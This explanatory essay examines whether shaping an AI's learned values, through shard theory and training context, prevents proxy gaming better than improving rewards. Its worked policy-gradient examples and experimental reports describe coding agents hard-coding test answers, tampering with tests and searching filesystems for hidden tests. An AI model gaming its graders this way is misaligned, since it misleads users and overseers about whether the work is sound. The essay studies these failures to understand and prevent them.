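# Does shaping an AI's learned values, rather than rewarding outcomes, prevent proxy gaming?

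## Proxies, rewards and the two meanings of reward hacking

Proxy gaming is behaviour that scores well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what an AI system's developers want, but fails to serve their purpose. Developers rely on proxies because most of what they want, such as a useful answer or a working program, is slow and expensive to judge directly, and training requires very many quick judgements. Proxy gaming is also called specification gaming. Most experimental papers call it "reward hacking", a term that also has a quite different meaning.

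The obvious remedy is to improve the proxy with more tests, more careful human raters or a stricter judging model. Some researchers think developers should instead shape what a model notices, considers and cares about, so that it never wants to game the score. Critics reply that whatever does the shaping is itself a proxy, and that the model will learn to exploit it during training like any other.

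### How a score trains a model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It produces an answer, a program or a series of computer commands by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. A policy is the trained model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or output. A policy need not have plans or intentions. For example, a policy that cheats 30% of the time puts 30% of its probability on cheating outputs.

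Developers set the weights by gradient descent. For each weight, this procedure calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower a measure of error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the error is how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. A language model has therefore already learned a lot before later training begins, including something about what software tests are, how people cheat on them, and what reward means in machine learning.

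Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and gradient descent shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The grader, which assigns the reward, may be a suite of software tests, a person, a reward model (a second network that predicts people's ratings) or a language model acting as judge. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer mechanically, and researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method assumes the reward faithfully represents the true objective. That assumption can fail even when the check is reliable, because the check may measure the wrong thing.

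### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the classic case, an agent (a system that takes a series of actions) that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

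The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

Nothing had malfunctioned. Points were the reward, circling earned more of them than racing, and training found circling. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, describes the points as a shaping reward, meaning a payment along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and one that in this case changed which policy was optimal. (That sort of shaping adjusts the score. Value shaping, the proposal at issue here, is training aimed at the considerations a model acts on.)

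### A coding agent and its tests

A simple modern counterpart is a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software. Suppose its reward is the share of visible tests (tests the agent can read) that its program passes, and it has only two options. An honest attempt passes 60% of the tests on average, so it earns a reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the user. The agent can also hard-code the answers by writing a program that only returns the expected outputs copied from the tests, which earns a reward of 1.0 but is worth 0 to the user.

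Let *p* be the probability that the policy hard-codes. Its average reward is 0.6(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* = 0.6 + 0.4*p*, and its average worth to the user is 0.6(1 − *p*). As *p* rises from 0 to 1, the reward rises from 0.6 to 1.0 while the worth falls from 0.6 to 0, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

Real agents game proxies. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while a hidden set combined the same features as a user would. For a database, the visible tests covered selecting, joining and grouping records separately, and a hidden test might need all three in one query. Every model could get a near-perfect score on the visible tests. One submission, supposedly a compiler, was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorized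 test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues measure gaming by the gap

Δ = *s*<sub>val</sub> − *s*<sub>test</sub>,

the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. If hidden tests track worth to the user, the honest policy in the running example has a gap of 0 and the hard-coding policy a gap of 1. The measure is less clean on real programs. Software whose features work singly and fail together also shows a gap, and a programmer of modest skill could write it in good faith. Weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*, which fits lack of skill at least as well as it fits a greater readiness to cheat.

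Current models differ widely in how often they game tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports December 2026 results from Gray Swan, an AI safety firm that ran each model through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

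Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier models unseen programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, especially on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying storage, then the whole filesystem for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Gui regards this as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answers did leak. That is plausible, but the behaviour of trained models cannot by itself establish how they learned it.

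### Pursuing reward and gaming a task

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used "reward hacking" for cases where an objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but perverts the designer's intent. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using cleaning supplies, on the theory that bleach consumption goes along with clean offices, it might pour the bleach down the drain. That second failure illustrates Goodhart's law, the maxim from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper also used "reward hacking" for what is usually called "wireheading", where an agent tampers with the machinery that computes its reward, such as a board-game player that interferes with the sensor counting its score.

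"Reward hacking" has two meanings. In the first, an agent finds an unintended way to score well, as the boat did. In the second, an agent pursues the reward signal for its own sake, so it cares about tasks only as a means to reward, and rewriting the scorer would serve it as well as finishing the task. A single action often fits both descriptions. The robot with its eyes shut might be seeking reward, or it might have shut them by accident early in training and had the habit reinforced ever since.

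The two kinds of agent behave differently when the source of reward changes. Suppose the coding agent comes to believe that its grader has stopped running tests and now scores programs by their brevity. An agent that hard-codes out of habit will keep copying out test answers, while an agent that pursues reward will start writing short programs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this contrast to define "reward-seeking". On this definition, a model seeks reward to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and changes what it does to suit its beliefs about what will score well. Merely behaving in ways that earned reward does not count as reward-seeking, however high the score.

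Their definition covers models that pursue reward for its own sake and models that please the grader for some further end, such as avoiding modification. Reward-seeking does not always involve gaming, because a competent reward-seeker does honest work if the grader rewards it. Most experiments that report "reward hacking" have measured proxy gaming without establishing whether the model was seeking reward.

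Gaming a reward in training also differs from cheating on a task described in a prompt. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* calls cheating of this kind "task gaming" and shows that either can occur without the other. A flawed training reward can teach flattery, or overuse of the word "genuinely", neither of which is cheating at a stated task. Training on documents about reward hacking can make a model cheat even though no reward ever favoured cheating.

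The distinction affects how to read experiments on finished models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of AI agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The agents were gaming a proxy, the visible tests. But acceptance was a condition stated in the prompt, so the result is little evidence about which earlier reward, if any, had taught them to cheat. That matters because a better grader in training would prevent only the cheating that a bad grader caused.

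### Underspecified and misspecified rewards

A reward is misspecified if it scores an unintended policy higher than the intended one. The coding agent's reward is misspecified because hard-coding earns 1.0 and honest work earns 0.6. A reward is underspecified if intended and unintended policies can satisfy it equally well. This would be true of the coding agent's reward if the tasks were easy enough for honest programs to pass every test and serve the user fully, since honesty and hard-coding would then both earn 1.0.

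| Reward | Honest: reward | Honest: worth | Hard-coded: reward | Hard-coded: worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified (hard tasks) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Underspecified (easy tasks) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

On the easy tasks, the average reward is 1.0 whatever *p* is, while the value to the user is 1 − *p*. The reward doesn't favor either policy, so the outcome depends on other things, such as what the model was already inclined to do.

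*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from another video game, in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The two policies earned the same reward until someone moved the coin. Different motives can also earn the same reward. A model that writes honest code for the user's sake and one that writes it because it expects the grader to approve will look identical as long as the grader rewards honest code.

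Which case applies can depend on the model as much as on the grader. *Countdown-Code* shows this neatly. The model has to combine a set of numbers into an expression that hits a target, and it can edit both the file that holds its solution and the file that holds the test. Khalifa and colleagues define two rewards:

- *R*<sub>proxy</sub> = 1 if the test passes, and 0 otherwise;
- *R*<sub>true</sub> = 1 if the expression really hits the target and uses each number exactly once, and 0 otherwise.

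Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking when *R*<sub>proxy</sub> = 1 and *R*<sub>true</sub> = 0. They train the model only on the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting. When the model can solve a puzzle, writing a correct expression and disabling the test both earn a proxy reward of 1, so the proxy is underspecified. When the model can't solve the puzzle, only tampering with the test earns that reward, so the same proxy is misspecified. OpenAI's o4-mini, which they used to generate example solutions, occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct answer.

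Models do not always learn to exploit a loophole that earns reward. Of eight off-the-shelf models that went straight into reinforcement learning on these puzzles, two learned to exploit the loophole and the other six improved at the arithmetic.

### Two claims that can come apart

The case for value shaping draws heavily on shard theory, which holds that reward strengthens shards, or context-triggered influences on a model's decisions. The argument's descriptive claim is that reward changes the model without becoming its goal, so knowing what was rewarded is not enough to tell what the model ends up caring about. Its practical claim is that developers can therefore avoid proxy gaming by shaping the model's values.

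The practical claim could be false even if the descriptive claim is true. The boat agent almost certainly had no concept of reward. It circled the lagoon because training had made circling more probable, and a coding agent can acquire a habit of hard-coding in the same way, without considering its grader. Conversely, even if some models do come to pursue reward, developers might still instil other values strong enough to prevent gaming. Evidence about what models pursue therefore doesn't show whether shaping works.

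A modest inclination towards honesty may be enough to prevent gaming when both earn the same reward, because the reward does not work against it. Value shaping is harder when gaming earns more, since the inclination then has to persist through training that favours gaming.

Developers can shape a model's values in three main ways. They can change the training context, such as the instructions the model is following when it earns a reward, so that the same reward teaches something different. They can train the model's character on a written account of its values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first learned from different documents of this kind. Developers can also modify the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity inside the network that encode concepts,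 to try to change what the model relies on when it chooses an output.

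## How a reward changes a model, step by step

Supporters and critics of value shaping are describing the same calculation, the policy gradient, which is short enough to work through in full.

### The update

Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives to an output *y*, and *R*(*y*) the reward for that output. The average reward is a sum over all possible outputs:

E[*R*] = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*).

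Training has to find out how a small change in the weights would alter this average. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. The grader's score for a given output doesn't depend on the model's weights, so changing the weights affects the average only through the probabilities:

∇E[*R*] = Σ *R*(*y*) ∇π(*y*).

No computer could go through every possible output. But the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(*y*) = π(*y*) ∇log π(*y*), and therefore

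∇E[*R*] = Σ π(*y*) *R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) = E[*R*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so a modest sample is enough to estimate it. For each sampled output, training changes the weights in the direction that makes that output more probable, by an amount proportional to its score. REINFORCE, from 1992, is the classic algorithm of this kind. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also limits how far one batch of outputs can move the policy. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rate or Fate?* that this limit doesn't change the main direction in which the policy moves when steps are small.

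The reward appears in the formula only as a multiplier. The other factor, ∇log π(*y*), depends on just the network and the output, so the network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it internally. Training can't directly reinforce a hack the model never produces, because only sampled outputs contribute to the update.

Yet the average update is the gradient of expected reward, so small enough steps raise expected reward on average. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a single choice among a fixed set of actions with different average rewards, the policy settles on the best action with probability 1 given unlimited training. No action's probability can fall faster than roughly 1/*t* after *t* updates, so the policy never stops trying any of them.

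Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an influential essay for the value-shaping side, relies on the multiplier and exploration. It suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", and argues that theorems about reaching the optimal policy don't apply to real agents because they never try everything. For example, a person who never takes cocaine doesn't become addicted, however rewarding the drug would be. Critics instead emphasize that training increases expected reward.

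Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but withdrew this in November 2022 as not true in general. The claim can fail because the formula changes whichever weights would make the rewarded output more probable, and those weights may have little to do with the reasoning that produced the output. Rewarding an honest program makes similar programs more likely, but it doesn't guarantee a stronger honest motive.

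### The coding agent, worked through

The coding agent can work honestly, for an average reward of 0.6, or hard-code the answers, for a reward of 1.0. Each action has a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If *p* is the probability of hard-coding, the logit for hard-coding minus the logit for honest work equals the log-odds of hard-coding, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

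In the version of the update that Mei and colleagues analyse, the logit of the action taken rises by the reward times (1 − that action's probability). The logit of the other action falls by the reward times its probability. Developers scale both changes by a step size called the learning rate.

Suppose *p* is 1%. In 99 attempts out of 100 the agent works honestly, and the update lowers the log-odds of hard-coding by an average of 0.012 times the learning rate. In the remaining attempt it hard-codes, and the log-odds rise by 1.98 times the learning rate, which is 165 times as much. The average change is 0.01 × 1.98 − 0.99 × 0.012, or about 0.008 times the learning rate, so the policy drifts towards hard-coding even though nearly every update moves it towards honesty.

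For any *p*, the log-odds grow on average at

2 × (1.0 − 0.6) × *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.8*p*(1 − *p*)

per unit of training, where a unit is one divided by the learning rate (100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01). The probability itself grows at 0.8*p*²(1 − *p*)². One factor of *p* is there because a rare hack seldom comes up, and the other because a given change in the logits barely moves a small probability. Adding up the time from a starting probability *p*₀ to 50% gives

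*T* = [(1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀ − *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) + 2 log((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀)] / 0.8.

This takes about 135 units if the hack starts at 1%, and about 12,500 if it starts at 0.01%. Making the hack a hundred times rarer therefore delays it roughly ninetyfold, but the average update still raises *p* at every value between 0 and 1, because the hack still gets 0.4 more reward.

Delay can still help a lot because training runs end. After 1,000 units, an agent that started at 1% would be cheating almost always, while one that started at 0.01% would have reached only about 0.011%. A third option can lengthen the delay. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) follows a policy that begins with 94% of its probability on one of three actions. If the best action starts at 5% and the remaining one at 1%, the policy is close to optimal within 100 steps. If those two figures are swapped,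 the policy first moves towards an inferior action and needs more than 7,000 steps to escape. An improving honest method could suppress a rare hack in the same way, but only temporarily if the hack earns more.

These figures describe average behaviour, but real training uses a finite number of attempts. If the chance of a hack stays at 0.01%, the probability that 10,000 attempts contain no hack is 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37%, and in those runs training has no hack to reinforce. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has proposed a safety test based on this, in which a run is judged very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if the expected number of hacks over the whole run is far below one. Such a low rate is hard to measure because so many different pieces of text would count as hacks.

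### Comparing outputs within a group

Many current systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes as a variant of PPO without a critic, the extra network that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO draws a group of *N* outputs for the same prompt and replaces each reward with an advantage,

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

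Only differences in reward within the group now affect the update. If every output earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If one output out of 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful output gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that larger groups catch rare successes more often and also make the update sharper when one appears. This helps the model learn from a rare correct proof, but it is dangerous if the output earned its reward through a hack.

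Rad and colleagues calculate how a model changes on average under an all-or-nothing reward. The result depends on *J*, the chance that the grader rewards a good output minus the chance that it rewards a bad one. Bad outputs disappear over training if *J* is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. If the coding agent's honest programs pass 60% of the time and its hard-coded ones always pass, then *J* = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model to write Python, deliberately adding random errors to the grading. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. This confirms the predicted direction of change, but because the errors were random, it doesn't show that a model will find a particular loophole.

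Applying their equation to the two-action agent gives the delays below, in units of training until hard-coding reaches 50%.

| Average reward for honest work | Update | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Plain policy gradient | 135 | 12,500 |
| 0.6 | GRPO, very large groups | 65 | 6,100 |
| 0 | Plain policy gradient | 54 | 5,000 |
| 0 | GRPO, very large groups | 10 | 100 |

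The last row describes tasks the agent can't do honestly. On these tasks, a hack that is a hundred times rarer takes only ten times as long to arrive, because a rarer hack makes the standard deviation smaller, which makes GRPO magnify the difference more. This holds only if the groups are big enough to contain the hack. With groups of 16, a very rare hack grows only about four times as fast as under the plain rule, and its delay is again roughly proportional to its rarity.

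Most groups of practical size miss a rare hack altogether. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, were concerned with rare correct answers, but their formula applies equally to rare hacks. If μ is the chance that an output earns reward and τ the chance that it does so in one particular rare way, a group changes the policy without containing that rare way with probability

(1 − τ)<sup>*N*</sup> − (μ − τ)<sup>*N*</sup> − (1 − μ)<sup>*N*</sup>.

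When the coding agent's attempts are sampled in groups of 16, the chance that a group contains no hard-coded solution is 85% if the agent initially hard-codes 1% of the time, and 99.8% if it does so 0.01% of the time. Meanwhile, the honest successes that were sampled become more likely, and part of that added probability comes from responses that were not sampled.

Dividing by the standard deviation also lets a tiny reward have a large effect. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus accounted for most of the difference in reward between outputs, and GRPO scaled that difference up to the usual size. The agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. Cutting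 the bonus tenfold did not help, but removing the division by the standard deviation restored normal performance. A developer using GRPO therefore can't assume that a small flaw in the reward will have only a small effect.

Many recipes add a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, usually a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Under the plain reward with this penalty, the best policy's odds of hard-coding are the starting odds times *e*<sup>0.4/β</sup>. With β = 0.1, a starting rate of 1% becomes about 36% and a rate of 0.01% becomes about 0.5%, so the hack's initial rarity makes a lasting difference here. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO still settles at a higher rate of rewarded outputs than the frozen model's.

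### When the rewards are equal

The analysis so far assumes a misspecified reward. On easy tasks, where honest and hard-coded programs both earn 1.0, the average change in the log-odds is zero at every *p*. Under the plain rule, the policy can still drift randomly, because each update makes whatever the agent just did more likely. Under GRPO, a group in which every program passes causes no change.

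Real groups usually contain some failures too, and then the model's initial mix of outputs affects what it learns. Rad and colleagues show that when several kinds of output earn the same reward and others earn less, GRPO concentrates the policy on whichever rewarded kind was most common at the start. If honest programs initially outnumber hard-coded ones among those that pass, their share grows until hard-coding disappears. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, describes the same pattern in a toy model, where the strategies a model first explores can determine what it learns.

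An early lead for honesty is therefore permanent here, whereas a hack that received a higher reward would eventually overtake it. This result assumes that each kind of output has an independent logit. In a neural network, different kinds of output share weights, so strengthening one can strengthen another.

### Exploration in real training runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 GRPO runs in which small Qwen models solved programming problems with a loophole. In one set of runs, the model could see the example tests and hard-code their answers, much like the coding agent here. In the other, it could write its own test function. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

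A higher initial hacking rate did not always lead to an earlier onset, which the two-action calculation would not predict. One reason is that the calculation treats each task in isolation, whereas in these runs reinforcing a hack on one problem could raise the chance of hacking on others, and some problems had a much stronger effect than others. Competition from honest work probably also matters. Putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orderings did, and Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the hard problems, where correct answers are scarce, at the end.

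Hacking also began sooner when models made more attempts per problem, as the sampling argument implies. Deng and colleagues used a simulator of the training process to pick four orderings of the same problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orderings. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. The loophole remained and exploiting it was still rewarded, so the new orderings only delayed hacking.

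Some loopholes are harder for a model to find. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models began exploiting one bias in the grader at step 68 and another only at step 478. They found a bias earlier when the behaviour it favoured tended to accompany good work. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) concludes that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly specified rewards. That seems right, and it gives value shaping a way to help, because what a model is inclined to try affects what training can reinforce.

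### Which algorithms pursue reward?

Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods are "model-free" because they don't plan by predicting the consequences of actions. GRPO belongs to the same family.

A planner, by contrast, searches through possible actions, scores their results and picks the best. If the score is the reward itself, the system optimizes reward directly, and a new reward function changes its choices at once, without any training. In best-of-*n* sampling, a simple case, a model writes *n* answers and the system returns the one that the grader scores highest. Suppose the coding agent hard-codes only 1% of the time and the system picks the best of 100 attempts. There is a 63% chance that at least one attempt is hard-coded, so if no honest program gets a perfect score, the system will usually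 return a hard-coded one, even though the policy rarely writes one.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is a disputed case. It searches through possible moves, but it judges most positions with a neural network trained to predict the game's result. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that such a system does optimize reward, because with enough search its estimates converge on the true outcomes and the network only saves time. Programs of this type will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, because they are rewarded for winning, not for the margin.

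Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching directly for high reward, but denies that AlphaZero works this way. AlphaZero searches for moves that score well on a learned evaluation. Past rewards shaped that evaluation, but it might track something that was only correlated with reward, such as capturing pieces.

The answer depends on how far ahead the search looks. In a board game with known rules, a deep search reaches finished games, where the actual result replaces the network's estimate. A coding agent planning a week's work can't look ahead to its grade unless it can run the grader, so it has to rely on its learned predictions. Branwen's argument is therefore strongest for games and for systems that can query their own scorer.

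Branwen's second objection is that even model-free training can produce a policy that tracks reward. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to pull the left one. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior. Suppose a second network also receives the history of its rewards, and the reward moves from time to time during training. After a few failures, this network switches levers even with its weights frozen, because tracking the reward brought more reward during training.

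This is the more serious objection for language models. Developers train them with policy gradients, but the models read test results, error messages and descriptions of how their work will be scored. The equation shows that the policy need not represent the reward, but it doesn't rule it out. Turner's essay also allows that, if the training tasks are broad enough, many of them might reinforce thinking about reward, while each task-specific habit is reinforced only in its own narrow context.

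*Physics of RL* (2026) studies that possibility in a toy model. The less likely reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to prevail, but in the model it always prevails if the training is varied enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models have in fact learned to pursue reward.

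## The shard-theory case for shaping values

The policy-gradient formula does not specify what a trained model ends up acting on. Shard theory, which Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set out in the online essay series *Shard Theory*, is one answer. The essays begin with how people acquire their values, then propose a way of training AI.

### From rewards to shards

In shard theory, a value is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With repetition, these thoughts form a friendship shard, which affects the person's choices when friends are around or come to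 mind.

Quintin Pope and Turner also describe how a reflex could grow into a plan. A baby finds juice rewarding, so it learns to grab a juice pouch that it can see. Later, it happens to turn round when it knows there is juice behind it. It sees the pouch and grabs it by reflex, and the reward strengthens turning round as well as grabbing. The juice shard has begun to respond to what the baby believes about the room, and with a little more learning the baby could choose movements because of where they will lead. A baby that wavers between the juice and a friendly adult gets little reward, so learning also favours plans that suit several shards at once.

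*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an essay that judges the theory one claim at a time, describes how shards might work in a neural network. Each shard raises the logits of the actions it favours, and the network adds up these contributions before applying the softmax function. In symbols, the logit of action *a* in context *x* is

logit(*a*) = Σ *c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) *b*<sub>i</sub>(*a*),

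where *c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is how active shard *i* is in that context and *b*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is how strongly it favours the action. Shard theorists say that a shard "bids" for an action. In this simple version, a bid is just one term in the sum.

The coding agent might have a shard that favours handling the user's data correctly, which activates when the agent reads the user's request. It might have another that favours copying expected outputs, which activates when the agent opens the test file. The essay leaves open whether real networks divide up so neatly, which is a question for research on their internals. It also argues that, for agents trained by policy gradients, the definition of a shard is so broad that it yields few testable predictions.

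### Why reward need not become the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward to completing its task when it can't have both. Turner argues that reinforcement learning doesn't produce such agents by default. For example, when someone enjoys pizza with friends, learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, which were probably about the friends, the shop and the slice. If the person had instead been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", learning would have strengthened that thought, and enough repetitions could produce someone who cares about reward itself.

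Turner then imagines a person who presses a reward button to train a robot to put rubbish in a bin. The robot eventually works out what the button does and could seize it. But training has strengthened the robot's computations about rubbish, so it judges seizing the button by what would happen to the rubbish. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons instead, and the rubbish would stay on the floor.

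Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that want high reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care mainly about that. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. For example, if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

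This second answer assumes an underspecified reward, one that is the same whether the AI pursues reward, the goal or red objects. It works less well if pressing the button earns more reward than tidying, because training will then favour pressing once the robot has tried it. In that case, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

In 2022 Turner argued that an agent has no more reason to think about reward from the start than about the colour of the walls, though he expected capable agents to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary motive. He has since accepted that pretrained language models could well think about reward early on.

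### The loss as a chisel

Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) uses this account to argue against a common plan for making AI safe. Developers would write an objective that captures what people want, then train the AI on it so that the AI cares only about maximizing it. Researchers call choosing the right objective "outer alignment" and getting the AI to adopt it "inner alignment".

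Turner thinks the plan rests on a misunderstanding of what a loss is for. The loss is the measure of error that gradient descent reduces, and in his view its purpose is to form useful circuits in the network. He compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want lifted paws for their own sake, but rewarding them moves the dog towards standing.

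Turner's main evidence comes from people. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on loyalties that past rewards helped to form, rather than maximizing the output of his brain's reward system or seeking the things that usually trigger it. According to Turner, all known human values arose this way, in learners that did not adopt their reward as their goal. He puts the strength of this evidence at about one bit, enough to double the odds in favour of his approach. That seems fair, since brains and language models learn quite differently, and a child's rewards also produce many values its parents would not have chosen.

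In the essay, Turner still thinks that, other things being equal, it is better to reward good actions and penalize bad ones, because doing so tends to strengthen the considerations behind the good ones. For chess, he would reward winning. But he rejects the search for a reward so exact that an agent could safely maximize it.

### Robust grading

Turner calls that standard "robust grading". If an AI cares only about its evaluations, the grader has to correctly score every plan the AI can think of, including plans designed to fool it. He is 95% confident that any such grader would give some inputs high scores for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to measure.

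A little arithmetic shows why searching harder makes this worse. Let *V*(*x*) be the true worth of a plan *x* and *e*(*x*) the grader's error, so that the grade is

*G*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) + *e*(*x*).

Suppose an agent compares equally good plans, and the errors in their grades are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. It picks the plan with the highest grade, which here is the one with the largest error. That error averages about 0.85σ when the agent compares three plans, 3.2σ for a thousand and 4.9σ for a million. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. An agent that studies the grader's weaknesses can find far larger errors than it would by chance.

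Turner imagines a mother who can choose what her son will care about. If he cares about whether she thinks he is working hard, he has a reason to look for ways to deceive her, but if he cares about working hard, deceiving her would gain him nothing. In the second case, he might still misjudge a plan, but he has no motive to look for plans he will misjudge.

The same reasoning applies to an agent's own judgement. Suppose an agent that cares about diamonds considers searching for a plan that would trick it into expecting a huge number of them. It evaluates that search by its likely results, sees that it would produce no extra diamonds, and looks for better ways to make them instead. Its concept of a diamond doesn't have to be perfect. One person may prefer pink diamonds and another white ones, but Turner expects either would keep making diamonds if they became superintelligent.

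He admits that such an agent can still go wrong. Someone else can deceive it, and one of its shards can skew how the others evaluate a plan, as when a taste for luxury makes buying a gold-plated laptop look like a way to stimulate the economy. But he expects these mistakes to be smaller and rarer because they don't come from a determined search for errors.

The coding agent could care about its test score or about whether the program works for the user. An agent that cares about the user could notice that hard-coding the answers would pass every test, foresee that the program would be useless, and write a real solution instead. This argument explains why an agent with the right value wouldn't game its grader. Turner's longest example covers how an agent might acquire such a value.

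### Training an AI to make diamonds

In an essay for the *Shard Theory* series, Turner tells a detailed story about training an AI to produce diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler to define than human values. The AI in the story kills everyone. Turner accepts that outcome because he uses the story only to see whether developers could instil a value of their choosing.

The AI starts as a large network pretrained on images and text, including an unusual amount about diamonds, so it learns the concept of a diamond. It then learns to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for approaching diamonds. Turner expects the easiest change for gradient descent to make is to link seeing a diamond to moving towards it, because the network can already do both.

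Gradient descent could just as easily link movement to shiny objects in general. The trainers therefore swap the diamond for a sapphire, some chairs or a shiny white object, and penalize the AI for approaching those. They might also put a label reading "diamond" under the real ones. Turner thinks the more active a concept is, the more the update will build on it, so the label should help the AI learn to respond to diamonds. An occasional mistaken reward does little harm in the story, because the trainers want a strong diamond shard and don't mind if other, weaker shards form alongside it.

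At this stage the AI can't plan far ahead and knows nothing about its training, so it can't approach diamonds merely to stop the trainers from changing it. Its behavior reflects what it has learned to respond to.

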